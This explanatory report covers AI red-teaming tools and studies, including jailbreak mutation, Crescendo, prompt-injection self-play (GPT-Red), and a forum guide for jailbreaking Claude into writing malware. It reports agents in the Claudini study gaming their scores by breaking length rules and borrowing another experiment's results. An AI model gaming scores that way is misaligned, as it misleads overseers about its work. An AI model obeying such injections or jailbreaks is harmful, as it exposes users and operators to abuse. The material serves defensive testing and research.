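If the best of 50 variants succeeds on 60% of requests and the average is 15%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A value near zero means the variants performed about equally well, so the published figure was typical.

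### When a thousand variants are one weakness

Suppose a search turns the bakery template into 1,000 successful stories set in galleys, monasteries and school canteens. If they all work because the target doesn't refuse recipes inside fiction, the target's developer has one weakness to fix, and the count mostly measures how long the search ran.

Testers can start by removing near-duplicates. Moshood and colleagues compared the words of each variant with those of its seed and of every variant of that seed they had already kept. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the distinct words in two texts that appear in only one of them. "Give me a bread recipe" and "Give me a simple bread recipe" contain six distinct words between them, and only "simple" is not in both, so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17.

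The minimum distance strongly affects how many variants and seeds remain. A minimum of 0.2 kept 11,081 variants and covered all 97 seeds, while 0.6 kept only 205 and covered 48 seeds. Moshood and colleagues chose 0.4, which kept 1,849 variants from 87 seeds. A later filter removed 13 more. But this method can't detect that the galley and the monastery are the same trick in different words.

Testers can also group successes by model and seed request to avoid overcounting. The 19 confirmed successes came from only 11 such combinations. Even 11 may be an overcount if several requests succeeded for the same reason.

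*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares jailbreaks by their techniques rather than their wording. It leaves out techniques that all the jailbreaks share and measures how much the rest overlap. Suppose one variant uses a story and leetspeak, another uses a story, leetspeak and typos, and a third uses only translation. The first two use three techniques between them and share two, so their overlap is 2/3. The third shares no techniques with either. For n equally weighted variants, the effective number of distinct jailbreaks is n² divided by the sum of all the overlaps, counting each pair twice and including each variant's overlap of 1 with itself. Here that is 9 / (3 + 4/3), or about 2.1.

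*ASPIRE* (2026), which concerns prompt injection, measures variety as the chance that two confirmed findings drawn at random belong to different categories. If pₖ is the share of findings in category k, the chance is 1 − Σpₖ². Four equal categories give 0.75, while four categories with 97% of the findings in one and 1% in each of the other three give 0.06. The result depends on how the findings are categorized, so *ASPIRE* calculates it separately for the consequence of the attack, the method, and the place where the attacker hid the instructions.

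Testers can also check which requests the variants work on. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* defines union coverage as the share of requests on which at least one variant works. If the best of 1,000 variants works on 60% of requests and union coverage is 62%, the other 999 add very little. If union coverage is 95%, the variants may exploit different weaknesses, but trying 1,000 variants on each request also creates more opportunities for the target to comply by chance or the judge to misclassify a response.

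To find out why a variant worked, a tester needs a record of how the program made it. Moshood and colleagues stored the full sequence of transforms for every variant. But when they compared transforms, they credited each success to the last one in the sequence, although an earlier one may have caused it. With the full sequence, a tester can leave out one transform at a time and see which omissions make the target refuse again.

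The record should also include the exact prompt and reply, the model version, its settings and each judge's verdict. Another researcher can then apply a different judge or count the attempts differently without repeating the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

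## How do developers use these tools to test and harden models?

Developers use prompt-mutation tools mainly so that they can repeat a test with little effort. People still decide what the model should refuse, connect the tool to the product, check the apparent successes and fix whatever caused them. Developers can then use the successful variants to train the model or a filter that screens its input.

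### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company's kitchen assistant must not give out bread recipes. The testers first decide what this rule covers, such as whether it applies to pizza dough or to a list of ingredients without quantities. Otherwise, reviewers may later disagree about the same reply. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that Microsoft's AI Red Team starts with the harm a product could cause and works back to the attacks that might lead to it. They also advise against using attacks that the model can't understand, such as Base64 on many small models.

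The testers then write, say, 50 plain requests for bread recipes and 50 harmless questions that the assistant should answer, such as how to store a baguette. They send both sets unchanged before trying any variants. If the assistant answers a plain request with a recipe, users don't need a jailbreak to get one. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this failure probably worse than a jailbreak that produces the same text, because ordinary users can run into it by accident.

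Ten transforms turn the 50 requests into 500 variants. Replies to the same prompt vary, so the testers send each variant five times and collect 2,500 replies. An automatic judge flags perhaps 60 of them, and people read those. The judge is more reliable on some subjects than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. In several tests they had to ask experts.

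If most of the confirmed successes used fictional scenes, the developers might then fix the weakness by training the model on more fiction, changing its standing instructions or filtering its replies. At Microsoft, the red team finds the weaknesses and the product teams fix them. For its Phi-3 models, the company alternated several rounds of testing and fixing, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a break-fix cycle. A fix can cause new problems, so the testers should also resend the harmless questions.

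Developers repeat the test after every model update. Resending the saved prompts shows whether an old weakness has come back, but a model can pass by recognising the old text, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in Shen and colleagues' tests. A retest therefore needs both the saved prompts and new variants of the ones that worked before.

### PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, began in 2022 as a set of scripts that Microsoft's red team wrote for its own tests. It is now an open-source toolkit with a component for each step of a test.

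| Part | What it does | In the bread test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Supplies requests and templates | The 50 requests for recipes |
| Converter | Transforms a prompt | Translates a request or encodes it |
| Attack strategy | Decides what to send next | Sends each variant once, or continues the conversation |
| Target | Connects PyRIT to the system under test | The kitchen assistant |
| Scorer | Judges the reply | Decides whether it contains a recipe |
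| Memory | Stores prompts, replies and scores | Keeps all 2,500 replies for later analysis |

With its simplest attack strategy, PyRIT works like a transform suite with a judge attached. With TAP or Crescendo, it works as an automatic mutator. Crescendo starts with an innocent conversation and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns.

Microsoft's PyRIT has a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a browser interface for testing by hand and a Python library for building custom attacks. The scanner runs "scenarios", which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes as reusable packages of attacks, datasets and scoring. In April 2026, *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post by the Microsoft blogger vsriramdas (2026), counted more than 70 converters, 53 datasets, 20 scorers and 10 kinds of target in PyRIT. *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version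 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and says it included techniques from garak, a rival tool. By early December the current version was 1.2.1, according to the package page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*.

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. In its announcement of the PyRIT toolkit, Microsoft wrote that during one of these tests, on a Copilot system, the team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. The company did not report how many weaknesses the test found or how long people spent checking them, so the time saving may apply only to the steps that PyRIT automates. In the same announcement, Microsoft described manual testing as slow but often necessary for finding blind spots.

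Vsriramdas writes that PyRIT provides the components "but not the glue", and suggests adding a small program to decide whether a product is ready for release, which PyRIT doesn't do. The program reads a settings file, runs the chosen attacks and returns a pass or a fail. Developers can run quick scans on their own computers, while a team leader decides which changes need a full scan. In the example settings, the program blocks a release if there is a single critical finding or if the product resists 70% of attacks or fewer.

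A pass mark like this is reliable only if the test is large. Suppose 28% of attacks on an assistant succeed on average, which is just low enough to pass. A scan of 100 independent attacks will still produce 30 or more successes about 36% of the time, and the assistant will fail. With 1,000 attacks, it will fail about 9% of the time. A change from pass to fail after an update may therefore be due to chance. The example mark is also lenient, because if 28% of single attempts succeed, an attacker who keeps trying will succeed far more often.

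In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) presents the resulting tool, which groups attacks as easy, moderate or difficult and produces a scorecard of success rates that a team can track over time. Microsoft still recommends that human experts analyse what the scan finds.

### garak and promptfoo

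Garak is an open-source scanner from NVIDIA. The user points it at a model and picks from its ready-made tests, called probes, as Aracan (2026) shows in *Red team your AI model with garak*, a beginner's guide from Red Hat. The user doesn't have to write any attacks, so garak is a quick way to check a model for known weaknesses, though a clean result means only that the chosen probes failed.

Promptfoo suits a team that keeps changing an application. The team describes its tests in a settings file, and its build system can run them whenever someone changes the code or the application's instructions. For example, rewriting the kitchen assistant's instructions to make it friendlier might cause it to give recipes to anyone who mentions a grandmother. If the file contains such a request, the next build will fail.

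| Tool | What it mainly automates | What the user supplies | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Custom attacks, including long conversations | A scenario or a script | 1.2.1 |
| garak | A broad scan with ready-made probes | A model and a choice of probes | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) |
| promptfoo | Repeated tests of a changing application | A file of test settings | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) |

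The garak and promptfoo versions come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which checked them on 9 November. The tools overlap more than the table suggests, because PyRIT also has a scanner and a team can add it to its build system.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, the company behind the tool, subject to the usual closing conditions. By November, Agent Security Index listed it as part of OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would remain open source. OpenAI said it would continue to develop the open-source version while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Promptfoo's owner therefore also makes some of the models that people test with the tool.

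Some newer tools automate the setup as well. Dreadnode's testing agent takes a goal in plain English, then chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the company's own paper, contrasts this with PyRIT and garak, which the user has to configure.

### Connecting a tool to a real application

A research test usually sends prompts straight to a model, but a customer's application may require a login and a particular message format, and it may stream its replies over a connection that the tool doesn't support. Walton (2026), who tests clients' software for the security firm TrustedSec, complains about this in *LLMHaxor Update*. A year earlier, testers had to write adapters before they could use PyRIT or a similar framework on such an application. Garak and other tools have since made this simpler, but Walton still finds the work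 "not exactly point-and-click".

Much of the difficulty also arises in ordinary web testing. The tester has to keep the session open, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire. Mistakes can make a product look safe when it hasn't been properly tested. If the kitchen assistant's server rejects every prompt as malformed, the judge will find no recipes in 2,500 error messages and report a perfect score. Walton warns that a tester using the wrong message format may not be testing the intended layer.

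Some clients also require testers to use a machine the client provides, which may not have internet access or allow them to install software. Walton's own tool, LLMHaxor, runs from the user's home directory with a small local model. Walton is promoting a tool and so has a reason to point out gaps in others, but more transforms wouldn't remove these practical obstacles. PyRIT can now reach applications through web requests, streaming connections and an automated browser, but the tester still has to handle each client's logins and restrictions.

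### WildTeaming: training on tactics from real users

Once testers have found successful variants, developers can train the model to refuse them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, describes a way to produce training data for this in bulk. The researchers started with two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They took messages from conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged and kept about 16,850 that drew a harmful reply from a model with little safety training.

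The researchers read about 200 of these messages and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for the same tactics and new ones in the rest. It found 105,438 examples, which they grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. Some clusters contained unfamiliar tactics, such as hiding a harmful request in a joke. A collection of 666 DAN-style prompts contained only 510 clusters, and 400 prompts from PAIR contained 162.

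To make a new jailbreak, WildTeaming samples several tactics and has a language model use them to rewrite a plain request. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that are off topic or have become harmless. For the bread request, the tactics might be a joke and a disclaimer, and the rewrite would be a comic monologue that opens with a warning about gluten and asks for the recipe.

WildTeaming was about as good as PAIR at finding one successful prompt, but better at finding several different ones. The researchers gave each method 30 tries per request and measured how often it found one, two, three, four or five distinct successful prompts. Averaged over those five targets, WildTeaming's success rate on GPT-4 was 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR. On Vicuna-7B, the rates were 88% and 60%. Variety matters for training because training on many versions of one story mostly teaches the model about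 that story.

The researchers used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with suitable replies. It has four kinds of prompt: plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. For example, if a model must not give out bread recipes, it should refuse a comic monologue that asks for one but answer a similar monologue that asks how to store a baguette. Without such pairs, a model can do well in training by refusing every comic monologue.

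To see what each kind contributed, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of the set.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | New WildTeaming jailbreaks answered | DAN-style templates answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
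| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, apparently because it had learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as a reason to refuse. But on a separate test of plain harmless questions, it refused only 10.0%, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds of prompts, so a developer who checked only plain questions would have missed most of the problem.

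The other rows suggest that models can learn about variants without learning what makes a request harmful. Training on plain prompts barely helped against WildTeaming's jailbreaks, and training on jailbreak-style prompts left the model answering a fifth of plain harmful requests. Even the full mixture worked much better on new prompts from WildTeaming (1.7%) than on templates from elsewhere (14.0%, down from 66.0% originally).

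Safety training on this scale did little harm to general ability. The score on a conversation test rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, and the win rate on an instruction-following test fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. But the experiments covered only one family of small models, which is now old, and the researchers used only 250 prompts to measure how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

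### Rapid response: training a filter on a few examples

Retraining a model takes time, and new jailbreaks keep appearing. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes updating a filter instead. The provider watches for successful jailbreaks and uses mutation, as attackers do to get past filters, to generate many variants of each new one. It then trains the filter to block these variants before they reach the model.

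The researchers tested this with six kinds of attack, including PAIR, Crescendo and ciphers. They gave each defence as few as one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each kind, keeping the style of the example but changing the harmful request. If the example was the bakery template with a question about bread, the imitations would be similar scenes about cakes, pies and biscuits. The best defence used these imitations, along with ordinary harmless messages, to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe.

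After one example of each attack, the average success rate on new prompts of the same kinds fell by 99.6%, a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tested altered versions that the filter hadn't seen. For instance, if it had learned from Caesar ciphers and number codes, they tested it with Morse code. The success rate of these altered attacks fell by 93.6%, a factor of more than 15, which shows that the filter had learned something beyond the exact form of the examples, though it was less effective against the altered versions.

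Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across the familiar and altered versions. With 1,000 imitations of each kind of attack, the rate was about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less consistently. Another defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the known attacks, also cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its advantage than the filter did when the attacks changed.

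Peng and colleagues report that the fine-tuned filter only slightly increased refusals of harmless messages. The true increase may be larger, because the harmless test messages came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the filter had trained on messages from the same collection. The researchers also used a version of WildChat without inappropriate content, which probably contained few harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, the kind that WildTeaming's harmful-only model often refused. A filter could therefore pass this test and still block a novelist writing a scene set in a bakery.

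The experiment also assumed that the provider can recognise a jailbreak after the model has answered. Somebody therefore gets at least one harmful answer before the filter improves. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone is not enough where a single answer could do serious damage. Rapid response works better where misuse takes many exchanges, or where attackers first try a jailbreak on something minor. The altered attacks in the test were fixed in advance, while real attackers could study the updated filter and design their next variants around it.

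## Do automated tools find more than human testers?

Automated tools found more than human testers in two of the four main comparisons since 2024, and human testers found more in the other two. Automation did better on a set of security puzzles in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a much larger lead for a trained automated attacker on prompt injection. People did better on jailbreaks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) and on prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Differences in the task, the number of attempts and what counted as a success explain much of the disagreement.

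| Study | Task | How people took part | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Jailbreak a small model with four different defences | Experienced testers, up to 30 minutes each | 52–88% | 0–68% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Solve 30 puzzles | Anyone who visited the website | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Prompt injection in 29 scenarios | A contest, where one success by anyone was enough | 100% | 69% |
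| OpenAI | Prompt injection against GPT-5.1 | Attacks from an earlier contest | 13% | 84% |

### Crucible: users who chose their own method

Crucible is a free website where Dreadnode sets puzzles for people who want to practise attacking AI systems. In a typical puzzle, the user has to extract a secret string from a model. Users can type prompts into a chat window or send them from a program, and Dreadnode supplies sample code. The site verifies each solution, so the results don't depend on a judge's reading of a reply.

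Mulla and colleagues, all at Dreadnode, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users between February 2024 and March 2025. For each puzzle a user tried, they checked whether that user ever solved it. Only 347 of these user-puzzle pairs, about 5%, involved any automation. The researchers counted all 347 as automated, although the user also worked by hand in 187 of them.

Some of automation's lead must come from sending more prompts. The average automated session contained 472.5 prompts and the average manual session eight, so programs would have succeeded more often even if each of their prompts was no better than a person's. Sending hundreds of prompts with little effort is an advantage, but it doesn't show that programs write better attacks.

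Users also chose their own method, and someone who writes a program to solve a puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Overall, 41% of users never solved anything, and people who tried a few prompts and left mostly count as manual failures, because the researchers' first sorting rule labelled sessions of ten or fewer prompts as manual. But in some cases self-selection raises the manual success rate, because a user who solves an easy puzzle in two minutes has no reason to automate it.

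Comparing the methods on the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty, and automation did better on 25 of the 30 puzzles. However, this comparison doesn't account for differences between users, and on several puzzles only one or two automated efforts succeeded. It is also uncertain which sessions were automated. Two language models helped to classify them, and Claude 3.7 identified 580 as automated while GPT-4o identified 881. Dreadnode makes automated testing tools and so has a commercial interest in the result, although Mulla and colleagues discuss several of these problems.

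People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues attribute this to human intuition on creative tasks, but their evidence is inconsistent. One of their main examples of human speed is a puzzle they class as systematic exploration, where they say automation excels. They also give a manual solving time of 167 minutes for a puzzle that, according to their own table, nobody solved by hand. The safer explanation is that people solve easy puzzles quickly by hand and save automation for the hard ones.

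### Conversations against single prompts

Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, hired testers instead of using volunteers. Most of the testers had examined at least three leading models before those models were released. They tried 240 harmful requests from HarmBench against four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using an ordinary chat window. Each tester had 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked the successes the reviewers approved.

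The researchers ran six automated attacks, including GPTFuzzer, PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG, against three of the defences. The fourth, Cygnet, was a closed product, so they quoted its developers' results for the automated attacks.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
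| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

People outperformed automated attacks against every defence. On the three defences that the researchers tested with automated attacks themselves, people's lead over the combined attacks ranged from about 20 percentage points on DERTA to 65 on LAT. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 34.2% of the requests with DERTA, 0.8% with RR and none with LAT. A defence's score against automated attacks also poorly predicted its score against people. Cygnet resisted the automated attacks better than RR did, but people got past Cygnet more often.

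The experiment didn't separate the benefit of human judgment from that of a longer conversation, because people could take several turns while every automated attack had to work in a single prompt. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. A person might ask the kitchen assistant about flour, then about yeast, and reach the forbidden recipe through questions that seem harmless one at a time. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that also works through conversation, because its code wasn't yet public. They suggest another experiment that limits people to one turn, which would separate the two benefits.

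Some of the automated attacks also used the model's internal values, which the human testers couldn't see, while the testers cost far more than the computing time. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better. The study is strong evidence that a defence can stop a standard set of automated attacks and still fail against a patient person, but weaker evidence about what automated attacks could do with the same freedom as the testers.

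### A crowd against one search program

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gave people and an automatic mutator the same prompt-injection scenarios. In each scenario, an AI agent did a job for a simulated user, such as handling messages or travel bookings, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material the agent read. The mutator used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts after seeing how the target had responded and how another model had scored each attempt from 1 to 10.

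The program succeeded in 69% of the 29 shared scenarios within 800 queries. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but the researchers treated the contest's more than 500 participants as a single attacker, so a scenario could count as a human success even if nearly all of them failed. The program ran only once on each scenario, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved its results considerably.

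Individual participants' results were much closer to the program's. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it did. People also spread their effort unevenly across scenarios, so these figures don't show how they would have done with an equal number of attempts at each.

The 100% figure matters for defence because a company that opens its product to hundreds of attackers faces something like the combined crowd. The individual scores are more useful for deciding whether to hire one tester or run one program.

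### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. PAIR, by contrast, gives instructions to an existing model. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned mainly prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the method as self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time.

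A round of training might work like this:

1. The training program picks a task for a defender model, such as summarising a user's emails. It lets the attacker edit one email and sets a goal, such as getting the agent to add a bread recipe to the summary.
2. The attacker writes a version of the email, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the text. It can repeat this many times.
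3. The attacker submits its final version. If it broke the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach, it earns nothing.
4. The defender reads the final version. The attacker earns a reward if the recipe appears, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

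As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from a public contest and had GPT-Red write new attacks on GPT-5.1. The scenarios were different from the ones in GPT-Red's training. In the original contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

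OpenAI announced that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The 13% is probably the average for individual human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. It can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded, because that share was 35% even against Claude Opus 4.5, the model on which contestants succeeded in the fewest scenarios. The human score would have been higher under the rule that Nasr and colleagues used, which counts a scenario as a success if any one person succeeds.

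Another result suggests that 13% was easy to beat. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red's lead over the human testers therefore comes partly from a capable general model with repeated access to the target, and partly from its training as an attacker.

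The contestants also had less reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1. The organisers hid the models' names, let contestants switch freely among them, and added GPT-5.1 partway through. It received fewer attempts than the other models. In most scenarios, contestants also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack to the user. If OpenAI scored only whether the agent carried out the harmful action, GPT-Red had an easier task.

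The result is good evidence that a trained attacker model can write better injections for a given scenario than a typical contestant. It provides little evidence about how the model compares with the best contestants, or about jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training. Wallace and colleagues add that people might find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also worked outside these tests, when OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

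OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% on the new model. It succeeded with 0.05% of direct prompt injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. The fall shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist this attacker, but an attacker trained against the new model might do better, because GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks.

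OpenAI also replayed attacks that people had written for the contest, and none worked on GPT-5.6 once a reviewer had corrected one grading mistake. But the contestants had written those attacks for older models, so the test doesn't show how well people would do if they could study GPT-5.6 and adapt.

### Where new attacks come from

GPTFuzzer starts from templates that people wrote, so it depends on human ideas. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can move further from its starting examples, but the training tends to make it repeat itself. For example, if a story about a bakery earns a reward, training makes bakery stories more likely, until the attacker writes little else.

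Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by separating what the attacker asks for from how it asks. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own test. One goal might be a recipe for rye bread, with the test "Does this text give a recipe for rye bread?" The attacker earns a reward only for the goal it received, so a trick that always produces white bread is no use when the goal is rye. For jailbreaks, the researchers combined that test with a general check for harmful content:

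success reward = 0.5 × goal score + 0.5 × moderation score

If the goal score is 0.9 and the moderation filter's score is 0.5, the reward is 0.7. A harmful reply on the wrong subject gets a lower reward than a harmful reply that meets the goal.

Even with varied goals, the attacker learned only a small set of tactics. The researchers therefore had it make several attempts in a row, showed it its earlier attempts, and rewarded it for differing from them. They measured difference by style and tactic, since requests on different topics, such as rye bread and pizza dough, can use the same trick. Beutel and colleagues report that the attacks remained effective and were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods. But the reward compares each attack only with the attacker's own past attempts, so a tactic can count as different even if people have used it for years.

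GPT-Red's developers had the same problem in early experiments with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, encouraged it to search for each one's particular weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that had worked on one model often failed on the others.

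One of GPT-Red's discoveries shows how hard it is to establish that an attack is new. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a novel class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. Contestants were already using this idea in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, across nearly 14,000 attempts. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers found it independently. GPT-Red's developers may well not have known about the earlier attempts, but the public record doesn't support the claim that only a machine had found this idea.

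AI agents can also design attack algorithms, a job usually done by researchers. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of 33 published methods and asked them to write a better algorithm, test it and keep improving it. Like GCG, the published methods use a model's internal values to search for text that forces a particular output. Against an open OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of harmful test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing one.

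The agents reached this mainly by combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas were mostly about how to restart a search that had stopped improving. The results were far worse when the researchers withheld the library and supplied only GCG. On one measure, Claude Opus 4.6's error was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it, even though it could still search the internet.

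The researchers think the agents may have lacked originality because the setup let them test ideas only by running complete attacks, while a person might examine a half-finished idea and see why it fails. They consider their results a lower limit on what such agents can do. The finding also applies to particular models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Most people reuse ideas too, and a few contestants wrote many of the attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording that worked in several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A program could have adapted that participant's template to the scenarios much faster than a person could, but only after someone had written the template.

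### What people still do in mixed teams

Someone has to decide which results would be harmful before a program can look for them. GPT-Red's developers set its goals, the material it could edit and the rules for a valid attack. Language models can help with part of this work. Beutel and colleagues had one write hundreds of goals from a few examples, but they also drew goals from a collection of requests written by human red-teamers, and people had already set the general safety policy that the attacks were meant to violate.

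A program also records only what its scoring rule covers. Suppose a search tries to get a bread recipe from the kitchen assistant, and one reply refuses the recipe but reveals another customer's address. The program would score the reply as a failed attempt, but a person reading it would see that the leaked address is a more serious problem than the one they were testing for.

Programs can also find ways to raise the score without doing the task. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an attacker found that repeating a string many times improved its score, although this revealed little about the defence. In *Claudini*, an agent that had run out of useful improvements began exceeding the permitted text length and starting each run from its previous best answer. This improved its reported score but didn't make its attacks work better on new requests. Another agent found a second experiment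 running on the same computers and began building on that experiment's solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and went back to an earlier point. People found these problems by examining what the programs had done.

It can take specialist knowledge to judge how serious an answer is. Li and colleagues also tested a model from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. Their testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the team gave them 240 hours in total for 43 questions. The testers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points. But the team had to grade the testers' answers by hand, because the instructions for their automatic judge didn't suit technical biology questions.

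In mixed teams, people usually choose the target and the first ideas, programs try many versions, and people check the results. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using manual, automated and mixed methods, with outside experts involved in both manual and automated testing. GPT-Red can also work from a person's idea. Wallace and colleagues found that a few examples or some general guidance on strategy were enough to steer its attacks.

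Mulla and colleagues recommend combining manual and automated testing, but their figures don't show that this works better than automation alone. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. The mixed group may have done worse because people often switch methods when the first one fails, which would give that group more hard cases. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns similar testers to each method.

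### Contests that pay people

Developers still pay people to attack their models. AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored the three-week contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The organisers, at the security company Gray Swan AI, gave the companies the attacks on their own models and planned to hold regular contests with new scenarios and the latest models. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

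The rules of a contest influence what people look for. Nasr and colleagues paid $8,000 to the overall winner, smaller prizes down to seventh place, and $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which another contestant could take by finding a shorter one. Each successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. These rules encouraged contestants to keep improving attacks that already worked, which gave the researchers more examples to study. They also offered no extra reward for a more harmful result than the one the organisers had set.

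## How are these tools misused, and should they be public?

Security companies and AI developers have reported many cases of jailbroken models since the start of 2025, but the best-documented ones show no sign that attackers used an automatic mutator. The attackers wrote cover stories by hand, used other people's accounts or switched to a model that refuses less. We therefore have little evidence of past harm to guide a decision about publishing a mutation tool. The decision depends more on what the tool would add for an attacker who already has those easier options.

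### Documented cases

In March 2026, a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim posted instructions on a criminal forum for getting Claude Opus to write malware. The guide named six techniques. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, gives examples that all rely on framing or rewording prompts by hand. In one, the user opens with harmless professional questions so that the model takes them for a security auditor. If Claude still refused, Trim advised switching to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), or renting a server for $3 an hour to run one with its restrictions removed. The guide also pointed readers to a reseller offering Claude API keys, which let a program use the model, for $4 each.

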